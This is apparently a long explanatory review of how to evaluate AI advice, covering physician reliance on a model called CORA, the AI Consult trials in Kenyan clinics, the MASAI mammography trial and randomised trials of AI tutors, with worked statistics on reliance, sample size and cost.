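Over-reliance means accepting bad advice, and under-reliance means rejecting good advice. Counting how often people agree with the AI measures neither, because they may have reached the same answer without it. Researchers therefore need to know what each person thought before seeing the advice, what the advice was, and which answer was right.

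Chanda and colleagues had all of this information, and used two rates from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues:

relative AI reliance = right advice adopted ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100%. The shortfall in the first is under-reliance on the AI, and the shortfall in the second is over-reliance. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

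The counts in the paper make it possible to sort all 736 answers:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Number | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance was 110 ÷ 171, or 64.3%, and relative self-reliance was 31 ÷ 48, or 64.6%. The physicians therefore seem about equally prone to both errors. But under-reliance lost 61 right answers and over-reliance lost only 17, because when only one of the two, CORA or the physician, was right, it was usually CORA.

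The table also shows that CORA alone was right in 473 + 171 = 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians, using their judgement, were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by copying CORA's answer every time. If they had always known when to trust it, they would have been right in 473 + 171 + 48 = 692 cases, or 94.0%.

Over-reliance could still be the more serious problem in a clinic. Seventeen patients harmed by advice their doctor was right to doubt might matter more, legally and morally, than 61 who missed a possible improvement. The counts would also change with a different model. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so users have fewer chances to be misled but also less practice in spotting its mistakes.

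The physicians judged whether CORA's citations supported its answers, and they relied on CORA much more when they thought the citations did. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer in 76.9% of the cases where they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 34.0% of the others. When CORA was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

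Citations were a sensible cue, since CORA was right more often when they supported its answer, but they also seem to have made its wrong answers persuasive. The experiment can't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Physicians who were already convinced by an answer may have been more inclined to see support for it in the source, even though Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the answer and the source separately.

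For judgements on a numerical scale, psychologists use a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 20%, the AI puts it at 60%, and the doctor settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure is useful for judgments of urgency or risk, where few people switch outright to a different answer. It doesn't show whether she was right to give the advice that much weight, so researchers still have to compare the advice with the truth.

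All of these measures require people to give an answer before they see the advice, which may change how they respond to it. Someone who has just written down an answer may defend it, but patients often open a chatbot with no answer in mind. The Oxford volunteers gave no first answer, so their reliance can't be calculated in this way. The Chinese trial did collect first guesses, so its data could show whether laypeople tend to believe the advice too much or too little.

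Bad advice is also rare when the model is good. Chanda and colleagues had only 48 cases in which CORA was wrong and the physician was right, so the 64.6% has a 95% confidence interval from 51.0% to 78.4%. Researchers can plant wrong answers to get more cases, but participants who notice many errors will start to distrust all the advice, and the experiment will then understate how much they rely on the real system.

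### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision tasks, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Combining the two tended to improve results when people alone were better than the AI alone, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

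Comparing assisted users with the AI alone is a harder test than uplift. Physicians who used CORA clearly beat their own unaided performance but still fell short of CORA alone. Uplift matters to a clinic where a doctor will make the decision anyway, while a hospital considering whether a person needs to check every scan needs the comparison with the AI alone. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most involved older predictive systems and few involved chatbots.

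Combinations can still succeed despite the averages, because a person helps if she has information that the model doesn't. Written cases remove most of that advantage by putting everything relevant into the text, but a doctor in the room can notice that the patient is pale or has stopped taking his tablets.

Even in the CORA experiment, where the physicians had no such extra knowledge, the gap was not large. They adopted right advice in 64% of the 171 cases and would have needed to adopt it in 147 (86%) to beat the program alone, if they still resisted wrong advice as often.

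## Tiers four to six in medical care: decisions, patient outcomes and costs

The physicians who tested CORA answered exam questions, so no patient's treatment depended on whether they took its advice. Researchers have tested two other AI systems on thousands of patients and tracked their health: AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes in Kenya, and a program that helps Swedish radiologists read mammograms.

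### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training in clinical medicine and often no senior colleague to ask. An early version of AI Consult gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In the current version, GPT-4o automatically checks the notes each time the clinician finishes a section of the electronic record, and a coloured signal appears. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the clinician can choose to open, and red means a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still ignore the advice.

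Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

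In absolute terms, the tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. Together with the 13% relative reduction, this implies that the physicians rating the visits found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. Care in these clinics may need a lot of improvement, but the raters also disagreed a lot. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

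The raters saw only the written record, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better records of the same care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that chance could easily explain. The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool, recording alerts they never saw, so Korom and colleagues could compare the share of visits in each group that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this was 35 to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were apparently ignoring most of them.

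Penda then picked a respected clinician in each clinic to promote the tool, coached people who ignored alerts, and told each clinician how they ranked among their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% among clinicians without the tool. Penda had also made the software faster, so coaching doesn't explain the whole drop. The model was GPT-4o throughout, and no accuracy test of it would have predicted the change.

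Two patients died during the study after visits in which AI Consult had flagged a danger. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool recommended oxygen in several red alerts, but the clinician may not have seen them, because alerts did not always appear on the screen early in the rollout. The other was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool, so the alerts were hidden. Nobody can know whether following the advice would have saved either patient.

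Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) made patients' health the main outcome of a follow-up trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had a treatment failure, meaning a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, or a harm such as a missed diagnosis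 or death.

| Measure | Tier | Odds ratio, with the tool against without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Three | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Four | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | Four | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Starting treatment for high blood pressure | Four | 0.68 | 0.37 to 1.23 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Five | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
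| Hospital admission or death | Five | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

A ratio above 1 favours the tool in the first four rows, and a ratio below 1 favours it in the last two. The family physicians, who rated 2,000 of the records, clearly preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But the trial found no clear change in the decisions it counted, such as whether a patient got the right antibiotic. Those comparisons involved fewer patients, and their intervals are wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. The evidence that clinicians treated people differently is therefore weaker than the ratings of their written plans suggest.

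Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds ratio of 0.77 still favours the tool because it adjusts for differences between clinicians and clinics. The two groups had quite different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585.

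This can reverse a result. Suppose the tool cuts the failure rate by a fifth in two clinics, from 1% to 0.8% in the first and from 4% to 3.2% in the second, where patients are sicker. If half of the patients with the tool attend the second clinic, their overall failure rate is 2.0%. If only 30% of the patients without the tool attend it, theirs is 1.9%. The tool then looks slightly harmful in the raw figures, although it helped in both clinics.

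NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the adjusted result, a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect, but because the adjustment reverses the direction of the result, the conclusion depends heavily on the adjustment being right. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the tool, but this adds little evidence because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall one.

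### Why patients did not do measurably better

Many of these patients would have recovered whatever the clinician did. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up on their own. As a result, preventing an error seldom changes how a patient feels a week later. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet about 96% of the patients in that group who answered the phone said they felt better.

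Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial, rating 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool because Agweyu and colleagues wanted to know what it achieves in ordinary practice.

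Some benefits could not have appeared within 14 days. NPR describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, the cold would probably have cleared up and the visit would have counted as a success.

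The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended. During that study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, possibly because they had learned what triggered the alerts. Any of them who then joined the trial's control group would have kept that knowledge, making the two groups more alike.

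None of this shows that the tool affects patients' recovery. The simplest explanation for a null result is that the tool has no effect, and the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with that. The interval also excludes the effect that Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%.

A fall that large was unlikely. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, as in the 2025 study, failures would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. The fall would be smaller if some failures had other causes, such as a patient who can't afford the medicine. Given the better diagnoses and plans, a small benefit seems more plausible than none, but the trial was too small to show it.

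### How many patients a trial needs

The size of a trial depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. They usually accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For two percentages p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation is then:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

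The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0177 = 0.0373. Dividing by 0.002² gives about 9,320, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 73,000 patients per group. Small effects need such large trials because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

This assumes that each patient provides independent information. Patients of the same clinician don't quite do so, because they share that clinician's habits and often the same neighbourhood. In the extreme case, where all of a clinician's patients had the same outcome, 90 patients would be worth no more than one. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect:

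design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how similar the outcomes of one clinician's patients are, from 0 if they are no more alike than those of different clinicians' patients to 1 if they are identical. Agweyu and colleagues expected about 90 patients per clinician and assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of only about 0.0056 but increases the number of patients the trial needs by half.

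| Failure rate with the tool (2.0% without) | Patients per group | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed correlation. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* lists correlations from earlier trials, including 0.018 for death or dependency among patients in Australian stroke units. With 90 patients per cluster, that correlation would give a design effect of 2.6.

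Running the Kenyan trial for longer would not have made it large enough to detect a fall to 1.8%. The design effect grows as each clinician sees more patients, so 50 clinicians per group could never provide the equivalent of more than about 8,900 independent patients (50 ÷ 0.0056). With 90 patients per clinician, the trial would need about 1,200 clinicians per group, and Penda has only about 100 in total.

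Bilal Mateen, another of the trial's researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. With a design effect of 1.5, a trial of that size could detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.75%, which is very close to the largest fall that a 13% cut in treatment errors might produce.

A common way to avoid such numbers is to choose an outcome that occurs more often, but that outcome has to reflect the quality of care. Korom and colleagues checked how many patients sought care outside Penda. Among patients who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% did so, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients seem to have wanted medicine they didn't need and looked elsewhere when they didn't get it. If seeking care elsewhere were counted as a sign of bad treatment, a tool that stopped needless prescriptions could appear to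 make care worse.

### MASAI and the meaning of "non-inferior"

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms in 2021 and 2022. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The researchers had to wait until two years after the last woman's screening for these results.

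| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers tend to be aggressive. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

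MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The upper limit of the confidence interval, 1.18, is just below 1.20, so the AI method passed. But the interval also includes 1 (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support. That figure is correct for the women in the trial, but it does not establish that AI support prevents 12% of interval cancers. By the formula above, a trial would need about 590,000 women per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size, and MASAI had about 53,000 per group.

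Non-inferiority can still justify a change if the new method has another advantage. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and breast radiologists are in short supply. But the choice of margin is partly a value judgement. A 20% rise would mean about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, and someone has to decide whether the saved work is worth that risk. The same data would have failed the test with a margin of 15%.

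The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. There were 11 fewer, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 33 fewer.

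Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening, after it, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble raises the sensitivity of screening as much as finding a dangerous one, but the woman gets a frightening diagnosis and treatment she didn't need. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the extra detection is a benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers need to be taken seriously, but some slow-growing cancers also have these features, and two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish them from dangerous ones.

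### Surrogates for death

Women go to breast screening to avoid dying of breast cancer, and the MASAI results don't show whether AI support helps with that. Comparing death rates would take many more years and many more women. Interval cancers are a fairly good surrogate outcome, because screening failed to catch them and they are often dangerous. But a woman whose cancer is found at screening instead of a year later may only know about it for longer. She lives longer only if the earlier treatment works better.

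Surrogate measures can also give conflicting results. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The upgrade made the program better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not those they had missed, where help matters most.

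Colonoscopy has a similar problem. Doctors use it to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that doctors consistently find more adenomas with AI in randomised trials, particularly very small ones. It is still unclear whether this reduces deaths from bowel cancer. Doctors using AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, another kind of growth, and according to the review, many of these removals may add cost and anxiety without preventing cancer.

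### Trials in which patients' outcomes changed

In spring 2024 the cardiologist Eric Topol counted 88 published randomised trials of medical AI. He wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none had death as its main outcome until a trial from two hospitals in Taiwan appeared that week.

That trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), involved 15,965 patients. A program used each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of dying, and warned the physician when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.99. The top of the interval is so close to 1 that a repeat trial would be useful, but the result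 is plausible because the reduction was mainly among patients the program had rated as high-risk, and those patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports another trial, in which alerts from an AI program did not lead to more follow-up scans. The program looks for hearts that pump too weakly, a problem doctors would normally confirm with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. In the AI group, 17.1% of patients had one, compared with 17.3% in the control group. Without more scans, there was little reason to expect the program to save lives, and deaths were similar, at 4.3% in the AI group and 4.5% in the control group (hazard ratio 1.00).

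The largest of these trials, reported by Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026) in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, included 21,603 patients with strokes caused by a blocked artery at 77 Chinese hospitals. Hospitals in one group received software that analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. Within three months, 2.9% of their patients had a new stroke or heart attack or died of vascular disease, compared with 3.9% at the other hospitals. The hazard ratio was 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93), and the difference lasted for a year.

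A score for the quality of care rose only from 89.8% to 91.4%, which seems a small change to prevent a quarter of these events, although the score may not cover everything the software improved. Deaths from all causes and disability did not differ significantly. The staff knew which group their hospital was in, and BMJ Group notes that physicians in the software group also received training. The trial therefore supports the whole package, and the contribution of the AI alone remains unknown.

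All three trials were in hospital patients, and the two successes involved a serious near-term risk that doctors could act on. AI Consult, by contrast, is used for conditions ranging from rashes to malaria, and most of the patients recover. Successes remain uncommon even in hospitals. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (2026), a review of randomised trials, found possible improvements in how doctors deliver care but little evidence on outcomes such as death, and rated the certainty of the evidence low or very low.

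### What the gains cost

Cost per quality-adjusted life year, the usual measure at tier six, is difficult to apply to a result like MASAI's. If the health gain is zero, the ratio is undefined, and it makes more sense to compare costs alone.

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist's reading costs $5, so standard double reading costs $10 per woman. A 44% reduction in reading saves $4.40 per woman. If the software costs $2 per woman, the health service saves $2.40 overall and only needs evidence that screening with the software is non-inferior. If the software costs $6, screening costs $1.60 more per woman, and a health gain is needed to justify the extra cost. A small gain could be enough. An average of 0.0001 quality-adjusted life years per woman, or about 50 minutes of healthy life, would bring the cost to $16,000 per quality-adjusted life year.

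Real costs would also include treating the extra cancers. A saved reading is worth its full price only if the radiologist uses the time for other useful work.

The ratio can mislead when a method is cheaper but slightly worse. A program that saves $200 per patient and loses 0.01 quality-adjusted life years has a ratio of $20,000, the same as one that costs $200 more and gains 0.01. Readers can't tell whether a low ratio is favorable without knowing whether cost and health each rose or fell.

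In Kenya, running the language model cost 4 US cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. The adjusted estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so each failure avoided cost $8. But the uncertainty around that estimate runs from 13 fewer failures to one more. Avoiding 13 failures would lower the cost to about $3 each, while one more failure would mean that Penda was paying for a system that left patients slightly worse off.

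Agweyu and colleagues also found that spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, a saving that more than covers the cost of the model. They made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation. It also leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software and coaching the staff.

Clinicians' time may be the largest cost. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At those rates, a clinician working five hours without a break would see 18 patients with the tool instead of 23, and the other five would have to wait or go elsewhere. In the 2026 trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits may have been limited to the early rollout.

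### What happens to clinicians' skill

A trial that compares people with and without an AI tool usually doesn't measure what happens to them when the tool is unavailable. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared how often doctors found an adenoma in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after their hospitals began using AI in some procedures. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports that the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, the study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors.

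If the AI caused the drop, doctors may have grown used to waiting for the program to mark a growth and begun to search less carefully. But nobody assigned the examinations at random, and other things may have changed over the same months. For example, patients in the later period could have had fewer adenomas. The study adjusted for age and sex, which helps only with differences related to them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about blaming AI alone.

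A loss of this size would matter more if doctors often worked without the tool. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 6 percentage points when it is on, but using it lowers doctors' detection rate by 6 points when it is off. A hospital that uses it in 80% of examinations gains 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 points overall. One that uses it in 30% loses 2.4 points, so it would have found more adenomas if it had never bought the software. A randomised trial of single examinations could show the same 6-point gain at both hospitals.

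AI Consult may have had the opposite effect on skill, since its users' first drafts set off fewer red alerts as the weeks went by. The effects may differ because AI Consult checks what a clinician has already written, so she has to think first, while the colonoscopy program marks growths as the doctor is looking for them. But the clinicians still had access to the tool, and avoiding alerts from GPT-4o isn't quite the same as practising better medicine. Penda could test whether their skills improved by hiding the alerts from experienced users for a few weeks and having physicians rate their records against those of clinicians who had never used the tool.

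## Outcome trials in learning, work and personal advice

Tiers three to five mean something different in each field. A doctor who has lost some skill can still do well whenever the AI is on, but a student who relies on a chatbot has to sit the exam without it. Schools want pupils to solve equations by themselves, so a pupil's performance with a chatbot is only a surrogate outcome. An employer may care mostly about assisted work if staff will always have the AI. People who ask a chatbot about a marriage or a job usually hope their lives will be better some time after the conversation ends.

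| Tier | Learning | Work | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, user judgement | The student solves or explains the problem at hand | The worker understands the problem, such as the cause of a software bug | The person sees her situation more accurately |
| Four, user decision | The student studies differently, for example by trying a problem before asking for help | The worker chooses a better solution | The person does something she wouldn't otherwise have done |
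| Five, user outcome | The student knows more later, without help | The work is finished sooner or better, or the worker becomes more skilled | The person is better off weeks or months later |

Education researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

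### Practice with help, exams without it

Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practised maths with a plain chatbot, with a version set up as a tutor, or, in the control group, with only their books and notes. All then took an exam on the same material without help. During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the tutor version scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the tutor group did about as well as the control group.

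The tutor version gave hints and held back the answers. It also had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while the plain chatbot often got the maths wrong. The experiment therefore can't show that holding back answers alone made the difference. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) adds that the tutor version only avoided the harm and shouldn't be cited as evidence of improved learning. Students with the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

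An experiment at an American college found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT or any other generative AI. Everyone then took a test, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, all without help.

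| | Gain with AI access |
|---|---|
| First essay, with AI available | 0.34 standard deviations |
| First test, unaided | 0.28 |
| Test a week later, unaided | 0.21 |
| Essay a week later, unaided | 0.24 |

The assisted essay overstated the benefit, which was real but modest in absolute terms. On the first test, which had five questions, students with AI access got about a third of a question more right.

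The students' chat logs help explain why this result differs from the Turkish one. Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of the AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and only 9% as having it do the work for them. That 9% submitted better first essays than the control group, but the advantage was gone a week later. The group was very small, and because students chose how to use the AI, the two kinds of user may have differed from the start. Still, asking what a paragraph means doesn't replace reading it in the way that copying a solution replaces working through a practice problem. In the American experiment, students with AI access also spent as much time learning, on average, as those without it.

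Holding back help may even be a mistake with some students. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor from the start, or with an AI tutor only after they had read on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who had it from the start did better than those who had to wait. The exam had money at stake, which may have given students a reason to use the tutor well.

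### Three tutors in ordinary classes

Three trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors as part of normal teaching, with very different results. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google's LearnLM team, reports a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, where teachers used Gemini in about half of their maths lessons. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, reports a trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice website, in remedial maths sessions in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial at the University of Maryland that randomly assigned instructors to add a chatbot to their course websites or teach without it.

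| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Below-grade-level students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Comparison | Ordinary maths lessons | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the chatbot |
| Duration | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Outcome | Maths test by an outside firm | The district's standard maths test | Final course grade |
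| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per year | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 in all courses |
| Use of the AI | 69% of students reached 12 hours | The typical student sent it a message on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever opened it |

The gain in Sierra Leone has a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. *Teaching with Gemini* equates the gain, made in eight weeks, with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that students in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. Classes with Gemini also got tablets or computers and a new kind of lesson, so the trial measures the combined effect of all three.

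In Tennessee, the higher figure of 0.08 is for the second year, when students practised more. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who runs Khan Academy, prefers a third figure, 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The lower figures are better for predicting what a district gets by adopting the programme, because they include students who left remedial maths during the trial.

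Oreopoulos and Low think the AI may have contributed little even to these gains, because earlier studies of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found similar gains per hour of practice. Those studies weren't randomised, and this trial had no group that used Khan Academy alone, so the comparison is only suggestive. The programme could still be good value. It costs about $15 per student per year, or roughly $21 for each 0.1 standard deviations gained. A human tutoring programme that costs $3,000 and raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, which is about average for tutoring, costs $1,000 for each 0.1.

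The Maryland result is the hardest to believe. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever used the chatbot, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the chatbot affected only its users, their grades would have had to fall by nearly two standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15) to lower the average by 0.29. A fall that large would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Participation in online course activities dropped by 0.90 standard deviations, which by the same calculation would require a fall of six standard deviations among users.

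The chatbot could have affected other students indirectly, for instance if instructors became less available because they expected students to ask it. But the trial had only 30 instructors, and a few strict markers in one group could have produced much of the difference in grades. Instructors also knew whether their course had the chatbot. Results from a common exam with anonymous marking would have been more convincing. The trial is better evidence that students ignored the chatbot than that it harmed them.

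### What separated the good results from the bad

The most obvious difference is how much students used the AI. In Sierra Leone they averaged about 15 hours, because their teachers built lessons around it. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student consulted it in only 17% of sessions where she made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but most students don't use it that way.

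Low use is common. Students in another AI tutoring programme were supposed to use it for an hour a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report. Making a tutor easier to reach doesn't necessarily help. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default on the exercise page, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it.

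Teachers can get students to use an AI tutor, but how they are involved matters. In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced the topic, had pairs of students work through it with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. The Maryland instructors chose the course materials the chatbot could draw on and could switch it to a tutoring mode, but then mostly left students to find the chatbot themselves. Only two instructors still had the tutoring mode on at the end of the term.

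*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) supports the case for involving teachers. Instructors of 55 science and maths classes designed their own AI tools, with technical help, for trials with 7,200 students. The instructors could adjust the tools in response to student feedback, and the students learned more.

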